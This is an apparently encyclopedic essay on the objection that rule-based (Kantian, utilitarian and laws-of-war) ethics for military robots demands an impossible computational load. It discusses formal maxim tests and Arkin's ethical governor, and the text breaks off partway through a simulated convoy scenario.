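# The computational load objection to rule-based robot ethics

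## Rule-based robot ethics and the objection from computational load

Rule-based machine ethics is the attempt to base a machine's conduct on moral rules, or on a whole moral theory, that people have stated in advance. Writers in the field usually call this the "top-down" approach. In the alternative, "bottom-up" machine ethics, the machine acquires acceptable behaviour from examples, rewards or simulated evolution. Candidate rules include the duties in Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, the Ten Commandments, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and the laws of war (the international law on conduct in armed conflict). Much of the debate concerns military robots, because a machine that can fire on people needs limits on when it does so, and armed forces already have such limits in writing.

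Critics reply that no machine could apply the rules properly in a real fight. It would need extensive knowledge about the world and people, and would have to draw many inferences from that knowledge in time to act. This is the objection from computational load, where "load" means the time and memory a machine needs to reach a decision. Wendell Wallach, who works on technology and ethics at Yale, gave the objection its familiar form in 2006, and a report for the US Navy repeated it in stronger terms two years later.

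### The appeal of explicit rules

In their Navy report *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), two philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University, describe how top-down design works. Designers choose an ethical theory, work out what a computer would need to apply it, and design the software to match. A robot doesn't need this if its designers can foresee every situation it will meet and build in the right response to each, because it never has to weigh moral considerations itself. Lin and colleagues call such a robot "operationally moral". They expect that robots with more freedom of action, in places their designers did not foresee, will need "functional morality", the capacity to assess moral considerations on their own. The objection from computational load concerns these robots.

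Engineers work best from a clear specification, which general moral behaviour lacks. War seems to be an exception, because treaties and military codes already set out what soldiers may do, and rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when it may use force) add detail for a given mission. Lin and colleagues note that this codified law makes programming easier "in theory". In practice, lawyers can disagree about how to read a law in a specific situation, and duties can conflict.

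Explicit rules also make decisions easier to explain afterwards, which an army would want if it had to account for a death. Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind and one of the founders of the field, said in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (Allen, 2010) that the strength of the top-down approach is that the rules state the ethical commitments openly, and people can cite them as reasons for a decision. Learning systems adapt better to new situations, he said, but once they grow complex it is often unclear why they produced a particular outcome.

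The most ambitious version of the idea came from a laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with partial funding from the US Air Force. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible under a code chosen by humans. They argued that proof is a better basis for trust than testing, because it covers the cases in advance, while software that has passed every test may still fail on the next case. The software can also present the proof in ordinary English to a human overseer.

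The approach is still current. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, describes how someone programming a military robot would have to define "civilian" and "surrender" in terms that its sensors can detect, and then code the response. The critics think nobody can finish writing these definitions.

### Kant's formulas and the quasi-Kantian machine

Designers of duty-following machines cite Kant more readily than any other philosopher. He held that all particular duties derive from a single principle, the categorical imperative, which he worded in several ways. Under the formula of universal law, people may act only on maxims that they could also will to be laws for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, stated as an action done for a purpose, such as "I will take other people's goods in order to become rich". If everybody did this, there would be no property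 left to take, so a Kantian rejects the maxim. Under the formula of humanity, people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

The formula of universal law attracted the philosopher Thomas Powers because it resembles a procedure. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he suggested that a machine could test the maxim of a proposed action for consistency and so classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Designers could strengthen the test with subsidiary maxims and supporting rules. His later chapter, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), bases the case for such machines on the claim that rules are "computationally tractable". In computer science, a problem is tractable if a machine can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The objection from computational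 load includes a denial of Powers's claim.

A machine of this kind need not be a moral agent in Kant's own sense, which requires freedom of the will. Powers asked only for a "simulacrum" of ethical deliberation, and remarked that a great many humans may do no better. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach likewise aim for artificial agents that "act as if they are moral agents". The term "quasi-Kantian system" fits such a machine because it tests or follows duties in a Kant-like way, and its makers do not claim that it has free will. Testing maxims is only one approach. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright starts instead from Kant's philosophy of law, and wants a machine's logic to expose conflicts between legal obligations so that people can resolve them by qualifying the rules.

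Lin and colleagues thought they had an "apparently conclusive" reason against duty-based ethics for military robots, namely that a machine built to obey its commander lacks anything like Kantian autonomy. The modest prefix answers this objection, because the system's makers never claimed it had autonomy. It doesn't answer the computational objection, because even a machine without free will must work out which duty applies in each case.

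To give duties to a machine, designers commonly turn to deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Let O stand for "it is obligatory that" and F for "it is forbidden that". An obligation and a prohibition for a military robot might then read:

- Surrenders(x) → O AcceptSurrender(x): if x surrenders, the robot must accept the surrender.
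- Noncombatant(x) → F Attack(x): if x is a non-combatant, the robot must not attack x.

The operators can be defined in terms of one another. Forbidding an action means making its omission obligatory, and an action is permitted if it is not forbidden. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who designed a control system for lethal robots, told Robohub that prohibitions cover what the robot cannot do, permissions what it may do, and obligations what it must do in specific circumstances. He thought the logic need not be deep because so much of it is already explicit.

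The ethical rules are short, and most of the machine's theory consists of other formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues combine three sets: the ethical code, general truths about the world (for example, that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, the first is later than the third), and facts about the place where the robot works, such as the floor plan of a hospital. The robot may act only if all three together prove that the action is permissible. A ban on attacking non-combatants takes up one line of the code, but the robot needs the other two sets or its sensors to determine whether the man at the window is a non-combatant.

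### From a doubt about computing Kant to an "impossible" load

Doubts about whether ethical theories can be computed go back at least to 2000, when Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent". Allen later recalled that he had begun with the technical question of whether anyone could actually compute theories such as Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's. Bentham was a founder of utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone affected. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) cited the 2000 paper when they wrote that key ethical principles "appear to be computationally intractable" because the consequences of any action are practically endless.

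Supporters and doubters of rule-based robot ethics knew each other's work. AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on machine ethics whose proceedings (AAAI 2005) include Powers's paper on Kant and a paper on robots and mechanized deontic logic, as well as one that compares top-down with bottom-up approaches.

Wallach gave his lecture on 10 December 2006, at a colloquium in Florida on the law of transhuman persons. In the printed version, Wallach (2007) goes through the main ethical systems, duty-based and utilitarian, and then comes to what he calls "perhaps the biggest issue". All of them, he says, suffer from versions of the frame problem, which is the problem of working out what an action changes and which facts matter to it without going through everything else. He ties it to the need to limit the computational load, and names three things that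 a system would need:

- knowledge of human behaviour and psychology;
- knowledge of the effects of its actions in the world;
- an ability to estimate whether the information it starts with is sufficient.

The lecture does not illustrate these demands, but the Navy report contains cases that fit each of them. One case, a medic holding a knife over a fallen soldier, shows the need for psychology. A robot under orders to prevent harm to humans would have to recognise that the medic is about to help. Lin and colleagues write that this would require it to grasp the situation as a whole, know when a rule has exceptions, and have a good idea of how people think. To show the difficulty of predicting effects, they take a problem from Asimov's fiction. A robot that may not knowingly harm a human can still unknowingly hand someone a glass of contaminated water, and a criminal can divide a bombing among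 several robots, with one placing the dynamite, another attaching the cord and another lighting it, so that none of them can tell what the whole job will do. Their case of a robot submarine that detects a surface ship concerns whether the initial information is sufficient. The ship presumably carries both enemy weapons and civilian passengers, and the submarine has little means of estimating how many people are inside an iron hull. It has to decide whether to fire based on the information it has or wait for more.

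Lin and colleagues restate Wallach's three demands almost item by item, though in a different order. They also make a stronger claim about computation. Wallach discussed ways of limiting the load and granted that considerable work was under way on software for incomplete and fuzzy information. Lin and colleagues write in their report that each of the theories "requires an impossible computational load". The word "impossible" echoes their preceding objection to utilitarianism, that nobody could calculate the utility of every action because even the short-term consequences of most actions cannot be forecast accurately. The argument is informal, with no formal proof that the problem exceeds some bound and no experiment in which a machine ran out of time.

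The report and the lecture make the same argument because the report relies partly on Wallach's work. A footnote at the start of its chapter on programming morality credits Wallach and Allen with many of the chapter's discussions, which draw on their book *Moral Machines* (2008), and the preface thanks both men for their counsel. The report's agreement with Wallach should therefore not count as independent support for him.

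### The theories under attack

The objection applies to consequentialist theories as well as to theories of duty, though it comes up so often in discussions of Kantian robots that it can be mistaken for an argument against duties in particular. Lin and colleagues aim it at "deontological or consequentialist/utilitarian" theories, meaning both those based on duty and those that judge actions by their results. Wallach was equally broad. His *Philosophy Now* article for general readers, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, lists utilitarianism among the "rule-based ethical theories", next to Kant's categorical imperative and Asimov's laws. The objection is therefore no reason to replace a robot that follows duties with one that calculates the greatest good.

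If anything, the objection applies more strongly to utilitarianism. The passage on the impossible load closes the report's discussion of utilitarian ethics, where Lin and colleagues have already argued that a utilitarian robot would have to forecast the results of every available action for every person affected, and might not finish in time. They then extend the objection to duty-based theories in a single sentence, without the separate argument this step needs. Allen, Wallach and Smit's reason for intractability, the endless train of consequences, applies directly to a theory that adds up consequences. How much it applies to a duty-based system depends on what the system's duties mention. It applies only indirectly to a ban on lying, since a speaker can usually tell that a statement is a lie without tracing its consequences. A ban on causing harm does require the robot to foresee consequences,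 because harm is itself an effect.

Read strictly, the report's sentence is also limited to "single-principle" theories, which derive all of morality from one test, as Kant's and Bentham's do. The laws of war are a list of specific rules, so a robot that followed them would not be applying a single principle. Lin and colleagues do raise a related worry about robots with lists of rules, which must recognise when a rule applies and have the information needed to apply it. They call this a challenge to designers, perhaps the biggest one, but do not call it impossible. Critics who apply the objection to a robot governed by the laws of war therefore go beyond the sentence they usually quote, and need to show that the three demands also arise for specific rules.

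Immediately after using the word "impossible", Lin and colleagues concede that humans appear to get by with "rough and ready" evaluations of a top-down kind, and that a robot might do the same. Allen and colleagues had already seen that the human case is awkward for the critic. They asked how an ethical theory can provide enough guidance for human beings if nobody can turn it into a computer program. A soldier also has a finite brain and no more time than a robot does. Taken literally, then, the objection rules out any machine or human that applies a moral theory completely and correctly, but it leaves room for a machine that applies rules approximately. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, similarly reported the 2000 paper as concluding only that moral perfection may be computationally unattainable.

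### Missing knowledge and excessive inference

The objection from computational load covers two different claims. The first is that a robot cannot get the knowledge it needs. The second is that it could not finish the reasoning in time even if it had that knowledge. Allen makes both claims in his interview when he describes a "computational black hole", in which it is impossible to "gather and process" all the information that a decision by the rules would require. Gathering concerns knowledge, and processing concerns inference. Elsewhere in the interview he makes the claim about inference alone, saying that there is not enough time in the world to compute all the consequences of an action, "even if one had perfect information".

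Either difficulty can occur without the other. In chess, both players see the whole board and know every rule, yet no computer can search every line of play from the opening to the end of the game. In the medic's case, the robot lacks a fact rather than computing power. If it knew that the man with the knife was a medic, the inference would be easy even for a slow processor. Without that fact, even a fast processor reaches the wrong answer.

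The report's sentence blurs the distinction between ignorance and computational load by calling the load impossible "due to" requirements for knowledge. Ignorance becomes a load when the machine tries to make up for a missing fact by reasoning, for instance by running through every explanation for a man's movements because it cannot see his insignia. Knowledge can also add to the load, since each new fact might bear on the decision. Wallach's demands combine the two problems in different proportions. Human intentions are mostly a problem of knowledge, because nobody can observe them directly. Predicting the effects of actions requires both knowledge of how the world works and long chains of inference from it. To estimate whether the initial information suffices, a machine must reason about its own ignorance, which takes time it could have spent looking or acting.

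Missing knowledge and slow inference also have different remedies. Better sensors, intelligence reports and identification signals supply knowledge, while faster hardware, better algorithms and a readiness to accept approximate answers make inference faster. A designer with only one of these sets of remedies has answered half of the objection. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* calls rules tractable, but this claim is about inference and could be true of a robot that doesn't know who is in the building. The proofs in Bringsjord and colleagues also concern inference. A proof that an attack is permissible guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true, and one of the premises is that the target is a combatant.

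Wallach observed in 2007 that computers can in theory handle more information than humans and consider more courses of action, and that connections to databases and other systems could give them richer sources. He thought people were better at framing a problem, recognising patterns and working with incomplete or inaccurate information. Pattern recognition in particular has changed a great deal since then, but his comparison suggests that the hard part of the computational load was choosing which calculations to make, rather than doing enough of them per second.

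*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a toy case in which a robot has one rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot stands in a room with a few coloured towers, and its designers have told it who owns the cans of each colour. It can therefore accept or refuse an order using knowledge it already has. The designers have removed much of the problem by supplying this knowledge by hand, but nobody has done the same for a robot in a street under fire.

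## What a Kantian test of a maxim needs to know

Designers gave the robot among the soda-can towers its one rule, but a machine that runs Kant's universal law test would have to work out for itself which actions are forbidden. Supporters of the test hope that the machine can do this from the wording of a maxim and a few facts. If they are right, the objection from computational load is much weaker against Kantian machines than against utilitarian ones.

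The test has four steps. The machine takes a maxim, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money". It generalises the maxim, so that everyone who wants money makes false promises. It adds facts about the world. Finally, it looks for a contradiction between this general practice and its own plan to get money by a false promise. If it finds one, it may not act on the maxim.

Computers are good at generalising a sentence and searching for contradictions, but the test gives no useful result unless someone supplies the maxim and the relevant facts. For example, "Everyone who wants money makes false promises" is consistent on its own. It conflicts with the plan to get money by making a false promise only when somebody adds that lenders stop lending once they expect to be cheated.

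### Powers's three readings

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), Powers considered three views of how the categorical imperative works. They differ mainly in what the machine has to be given besides the maxim.

On the view Powers called mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do from the facts and its maxims, a job that suits deontic logic. But the test may be empty. Powers had already conceded in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. It would reject "I will keep my word by breaking it", but it would allow a false promise to repay a loan unless somebody had added supporting rules about lenders and trust.

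The commonsense view adds such rules and allows exceptions to them. Lenders, for example, believe promises unless they have a reason to distrust the borrower. Ordinary logic handles exceptions badly because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, name Raymond Reiter's default logic as the natural tool for reasoning with exceptions. A default rule lets the machine draw a conclusion unless something in its information blocks that conclusion. Designers must therefore supply both the rules and the conditions that defeat them, and it is hard to see where the list of conditions would end. If they omit an exception, the machine will apply the rule even where that exception holds.

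On Powers's remaining view, the machine judges a new maxim by whether it coheres with the system of maxims it already holds. He compared this to belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. The machine needs a sound system of maxims to start from and a way to decide which maxim to give up in a conflict. Coherence alone provides neither, since a thoroughly wicked set of maxims can be coherent, and dropping either of two conflicting maxims restores coherence. Dyoub and colleagues also find it unclear how the machine would carry out the update. Powers discussed all three views only in the abstract and didn't implement any of them.

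Powers argues that rules are tractable because of the form of Kant's theory. A utilitarian machine has to calculate the prospects of everyone an action might affect, whereas a Kantian machine applies a procedure to a maxim and gets a rule, which a computer can then follow. *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021) quotes Powers's article as saying that rules are tractable "for the most part". Powers adds that machines have no weakness of will, so a machine does what it has concluded it ought to do. These are good reasons to think that a machine can follow a rule it already has, but on two of Powers's three views, deriving the rule depends on a body of knowledge that he did not supply.

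### Olson's logic of the universal law

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) turns the test into a formal system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The system's only moral axiom is Kant's, whereas many earlier systems contain a list of moral axioms such as "do not harm". It derives particular duties from Kant's axiom with the help of non-moral facts.

A maxim in this logic has two parts, an action and a purpose. Olson's main example is Karli, who wants to travel and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim reads:

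- For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

Anyone who acts on a maxim performs its action and wills its purpose. In the logic, one can also infer that the action causes the purpose, because a rational person does not choose useless means. Including the purpose lets Olson distinguish cases that a plain ban on harm would treat alike. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, while someone who cuts a rival to get a job does not.

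To generalise a maxim, the machine replaces names with variables. The agent and everything named in the purpose become "every", and names that occur only in the action become "some". Karli's maxim turns into:

- For every agent a: Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → there is an agent b such that Does(a, falsePromise(b))

In the universalized maxim, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. It does not mention Jan, because the test concerns false promising in general, not a world in which everybody lies to Jan.

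Philosophers disagree about the kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if the action becomes impossible once everyone does it. False promising fails because no one could make a false promise once the practice of promising had died out. Murder passes this test, since people could still murder however common it became. The teleological interpretation relies on purposes that rational beings supposedly have by nature. Olson adopts the practical interpretation, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend. On this reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim.

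Rules about willing turn this loss of effectiveness into a formal contradiction. Nobody can will something and its opposite, whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it, and only the living can will anything. Before the proof can start, Karli also needs three facts, which Olson writes in by hand:

- Somebody other than Karli wants money to travel.
- Promising to repay gets a person the money only if the other party believes the promise.
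- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Karli wills the generalised maxim. Somebody else wants travel money and so makes a false promise. Nobody then believes promises to repay, so such promises, including Karli's to Jan, no longer bring in money. Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills, so she wills that her false promise is useless. But in willing her own maxim, she wills that the promise works. The two are inconsistent, so the maxim is impermissible.

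The premise about belief is false, since people make false promises every day and lenders still lend. It is also too strong for the proof. If one false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises, Karli's own lie does so, and the contradiction follows from her maxim without any generalising. Olson recognises that the problem arises because promising survives occasional abuse, while the logic can express "every" and "some" but not "few" or "most". A realistic premise would have to state how much cheating lenders tolerate before they stop trusting people, which is an empirical question.

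The result in the murder case depends on generalising the maxim. Karli plans to kill the other candidate for a job so that she will be hired and hold the job securely. Olson supplies two facts: killing a rival secures a job only if nobody kills the killer, and somebody else wants to be hired instead of Karli. If everyone acts on the maxim, that person murders Karli, so killing the other candidate no longer gets her a secure job. Olson admits that the second fact is a strong assumption, but defends it by saying that Karli can never be certain there is no such person.

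In the last case, Karli resolves never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. The supplied facts are that everyone wants leisure and that every living agent needs help from somebody else. If nobody helped anyone, Karli would be dead and could not will anything. The test therefore yields a duty to help somebody at some time, which Kantians call an imperfect duty because it leaves open whom to help and when. That duty would be of little use to a robot deciding whether to go back for a wounded soldier. Olson supports the premise that every agent needs help with the examples of infants who need feeding and sick people who need doctors. These examples don't cover robots, so a robot testing its own maxim would need another argument.

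Each of these verdicts is therefore conditional on background facts. Olson says the logic needs "sufficient (non-normative) background knowledge". Each case uses only two or three facts, but Olson chose them knowing what the proof had to show. A robot with a large store of facts would have to find the relevant ones without that advantage, so the small number of facts per case may not ease the worry about load.

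Missing facts can also make the test more permissive, but never stricter. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from it. No algorithm can confirm this in every case for a logic with "every" and "some". Removing a fact can remove contradictions but cannot add any. Without the premise about belief in promises, for example, the test permits Karli to cheat Jan. An armed robot using this test would therefore be permitted to do the most when it knew the least. The robot that Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed errs toward inaction instead, because it may act only on a proof that the action is permissible, and it does not act if a fact needed for the proof is missing.

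### Facts in other formalisations

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had earlier put the universal law test into software by adding about 100 lines of code to an existing deontic logic. The program runs in Isabelle, a tool that finds and checks mathematical proofs, and can list the facts behind each verdict. It represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal. Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kantian philosophy, one of which requires that obligations never contradict each other. The system passes all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passes two, and the existing logic on its own passes none. The perfect score is unsurprising, because Singh used the tests while building the system. None of the tests checks whether a machine could find its own facts.

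The main proofs show why lying is wrong and joking is not. Singh assumes a "convention of trust", that nobody believes a statement if everyone who utters it is lying. Universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal, which depends on the listener believing the falsehood, whereas a joker only needs to amuse. This premise is more believable than Olson's because it concerns what happens when everyone lies, and so allows for occasional liars in the actual world.

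A harder case is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Following Korsgaard, Singh treats the murderer as a liar too, since he hides his intentions, and the program derives that the householder may lie to him. The set-up includes assumptions about what the murderer believes and about what people notice when everyone adopts a maxim. According to a comment in the code, these common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. Here again, the program readily permits an act when it is given few facts.

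Singh argues that Kantian ethics nevertheless needs far less data than consequentialism, because a machine evaluates the structure of an action, and an action has the same representation whether it affects one person or a million. This is true of the maxim, but the machine must also work out what would happen if everyone acted on it. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, takes an example from a related proposal by Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson. A man wants to steal a watch from a shop. If everyone in his position did the same, shops would tighten security until stealing a watch was close to impossible, so his plan fails the test. To reach that verdict, the machine must predict how shopkeepers would respond to a level of theft that has never occurred.

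McDonald objects that such a machine would need a conception of rational belief, an understanding of what people count as reasons, and something like imagination. McDonald doubted that the neural networks of 2022 could meet these requirements. That doubt is weaker now that language models can describe an imaginary world of watch thieves in some detail, but the test still requires such knowledge.

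Kant's formula of humanity needs knowledge of another kind. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, have the user write a model of the situation first. It lists the available actions and their consequences, what causes what, the goal of each action, the people involved, and whether each event affects each person for better or worse. The program then applies two definitions:

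- An action treats a person as a means if something that affects the person helps to bring about the goal. On a broader reading, it is enough that any direct consequence affects the person.
- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits the person and none harms them.

The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. In Lindner and Bentzen's version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money. Their model contains no facts about lenders or trust. They do specify that the borrowing and Bob's goal both affect Alice badly, which leaves the program little to work out. The system cannot deal with Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, because Lindner and Bentzen could not say what would count as advancing humanity.

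To apply this test, a soldier or a robot must know who is nearby and what the action will do to them, information that is scarce in a fight. An agent can also pass the test through ignorance, because the models contain only what the agent considers possible. A robot that has not noticed a family in the cellar does not, by this test, treat the family as a means. The test is strict about enemies. Lindner and Bentzen point out that even a person fighting off a murderer would have to include the murderer's good among their goals. Shooting a sentry to take a bridge would fail unless taking the bridge benefited the sentry, so an army could not fight by this principle.

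### A feigned surrender

None of these works carries a military maxim through to a verdict. As an invented illustration, suppose that the planning software of a combat robot proposes the maxim "I will feign surrender in order to get within range." Olson's method turns it into a general practice in which every fighter who wants to get within range of an enemy feigns surrender to that enemy. To reach a prohibition, the robot needs the following facts, none of which is moral:

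1. Other fighters also want to get within range of their enemies.
2. Soldiers understand certain signals, such as a white flag, as surrender, and the robot's planned movements include one of these.
3. The robot will go on fighting, so its signal is false.
4. Feigning surrender gets a fighter within range only if the enemy holds fire.
5. The enemy holds fire only if he believes that the surrender is real.
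6. If every fighter who wants to close in feigns surrender, soldiers find out.
7. Soldiers who have found out no longer believe any signal of surrender, because they cannot tell a false one from a true one at a distance.

The proof then follows the same steps as Karli's. False surrenders are everywhere, so soldiers learn of them, stop trusting surrenders, and shoot at anyone who approaches under a white flag. Feigning surrender no longer gets the robot within range, although its maxim presupposes that it does.

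The weak point is the claim that the enemy holds fire only if he believes the signal. His orders may require him to accept every apparent surrender, even one he doubts. Disciplined troops would then hold fire even if false surrenders were common, so the trick would keep working and the robot would be allowed to use it. Yet a Kantian would presumably want to forbid the trick against disciplined troops above all. Avoiding this result requires knowing how soldiers behave under such orders and how long their discipline would last.

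Most of the list is general knowledge about soldiers. The robot doesn't need information about who is in front of it or what he intends, because it is testing its own maxim and has access to its own plan. The test therefore makes two of Wallach's three demands in a mild form, since the knowledge of psychology and effects it requires is general enough for people to write down in advance. His remaining demand, that the machine judge whether its information is sufficient, is a bigger problem. If the robot lacks any step in the argument from false surrenders to enemy fire, it finds no contradiction, and the procedure can't distinguish a harmless maxim from one about which the robot has too little information.

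### How specifically to describe a maxim

Suppose the planner instead words the same manoeuvre as "I will raise a white cloth in order to get within range." This description is true, but the maxim will pass the test if the robot doesn't connect the cloth with surrender. Olson gives a similar example, in which Karli's murder of Jan is described as destroying "a collection of cells". Olson's proofs take the wording of each maxim as given, which Olson calls a "sincere limitation".

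A description can also be too narrow. Singh discusses a man who makes it his maxim to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only the John Does would lie, and trust would survive, so the maxim would pass the test. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. A machine could disregard the name as morally irrelevant only if it had a way to tell which circumstances are relevant, and Singh leaves that to future work.

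Olson's logic blocks the John Doe case because it turns names into variables and leaves circumstances out of maxims. A designer can still hide the circumstances inside the action, for example as "feign surrender at a bridge before dawn". Feigned surrenders of this kind would be too rare to make soldiers distrust white flags in general, so the maxim would pass. A planner that searches for permissible ways to reach its goal could find such wordings without anyone intending it.

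Leaving out circumstances also causes problems, since so much in war depends on them. Singh imagines a drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory when shrapnel could hit the hospital next door. The suggested maxim gives the war as the circumstance, the bombing of a factory beside a hospital as the act, and an early end to the fighting as the goal. Someone had to decide which details were relevant to the maxim, including the hospital but leaving out others, such as the colour of the factory roof.

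Social knowledge can change whether a maxim passes the test. Critics of Kant have worried that the maxim of a man who marries a man fails, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Singh reports the usual Kantian answer, that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can adopt. To word the maxim this way, a machine must know that people generally marry for love.

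Singh suggests automating the choice with rules of thumb for "moral closeness", or with machine learning that picks out maxims from examples. Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that Kantians rely on practical judgment to decide which facts belong in a maxim, and argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do an equivalent job. Olson is more cautious, noting that O'Neill and the philosopher Barbara Herman thought that describing an action properly probably takes moral judgment. If they are right, the Kantian machine still needs moral knowledge. Its designers have taken that knowledge out of the axioms, but they or some other system must put it back when they word the maxim, and a faster processor would not help with this.

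### Testing maxims before deployment

A designer can accept most of this and reply that the robot need not run the test in the field. Ethicists, lawyers and soldiers could word the maxims beforehand, check the facts, run the proofs on a large computer for as long as it takes, and load the results into the robot as rules. Singh's software already works roughly like this, with a person entering each case by hand. The reply is convincing for the feigned surrender, because the facts about white flags and trust change slowly and the laws of war already forbid killing an enemy by feigning surrender. The robot can follow that ban without deriving it.

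The reply works less well for unforeseen plans. A robot with the functional morality that Lin, Bekey and Abney describe will sometimes produce a maxim not on the list. It can refuse every untested maxim, which is safe in many settings but could leave it idle when a comrade needs help. It can look for the nearest stored rule, which brings back the problem of description. Or it can run the test itself with whatever facts it has.

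Stored verdicts also depend on the conditions under which people proved them. If one side in a war starts to feign surrender routinely, soldiers' beliefs change, and so do the facts behind any rule about white flags. Designers could store the supporting facts next to each rule and have people review the rule when a fact no longer holds. This is a modest version of the updating Powers had in mind for a coherent system of maxims, with human reviewers doing the part he left open.

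A robot with stored rules also has to recognise when a rule applies. This is fairly easy for a ban on feigning surrender, because the robot can check its own plan for the forbidden signals. Applying a rule against attacking people who have surrendered depends on what someone else is doing, and no proof completed before deployment can establish whether a man walking towards the robot with his hands up has surrendered.

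## How the ethical governor applies the laws of war

The best-known rule-based design for a military robot does not use Kant's test. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of it at Georgia Tech in 2009, with money from the US Army Research Office. They took the laws of war and the rules of engagement as given and coded them as prohibitions and obligations, so the robot only has to check each attack against these rules before making it. They called the component that does the checking an "ethical governor", after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running within safe bounds.

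The rest of the robot's control system perceives the surroundings, makes plans and proposes actions. Any proposal to use lethal force must pass through the governor before it reaches the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner later described the governor as a "bolt-on component" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012). Formally, if a proposed lethal response belongs to the set of unethical responses, the governor replaces it with the null response (doing nothing) or an acceptable alternative. The governor never starts an attack. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin wrote that he hoped robots with such a component might behave more humanely than soldiers under stress.

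### Rules as constraints

The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. The one that protects cultural property reads roughly as follows:

- Type: prohibition
- Origin: laws of war
- Status: active
- Description: nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science
- Logical form: TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

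The description is for human operators, so that the system can show them why it held fire. The system itself applies the rule's logical form, which forbids an attack when the robot has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark.

The description concerns what an attack would hit, but the designers made the formula test distance instead, which a machine can do if it has a map of the landmarks. As a result, the constraint also forbids an attack near a mosque that would leave the mosque untouched. The formula also omits the legal rule that a protected building can lose its protection when troops fight from it. Both simplifications make the robot hold fire more often than the law requires. Somebody still has to choose the distance and list the landmarks.

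The ethical governor stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. It stores constraints from the rules of engagement in short-term memory because they differ from mission to mission. A constraint affects a decision only if it is marked as active. Arkin told Robohub that his group never tried to encode all the laws of war, only those relevant to a narrow mission. The robot therefore does not have to work out which rules matter, because people decide that in advance.

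### Two simulated decisions

The group tested the prototype in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated uncrewed aircraft patrolled an area with two zones where it was allowed to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles. To test the governor, the experimenters had the underlying controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified. The governor evaluates these proposals only if there is a military need and a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it.

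In one scenario, which Arkin and his colleagues based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The decision runs as follows:

1. The perceptual system gives the group a class, here enemy combatants, and a certainty value. The governor compares this value with a threshold that people set before the mission. The soldiers pass. If they had not, the aircraft could have manoeuvred to get a better look.
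2. An evidence module turns the sensor data, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into logical assertions. It posts them in a shared memory called the blackboard. They include the assertions that the target is a group of soldiers, that it lies within the permitted zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark.
3. The governor fetches the active constraints.
4. An interpreter evaluates the prohibitions, all of which must come out false. The one on cultural property comes out true, because the designers counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark.
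5. The governor suppresses the attack, and the aircraft resumes its mission. The planning system learns which constraint was responsible, so that it can look for another plan and inform the commander.

In the other scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. At first, no prohibition is true. That would make the attack permissible in ordinary deontic logic, but the governor also requires at least one obligation to be true. This requirement is met because the rules of engagement include an obligation to engage enemy convoys.

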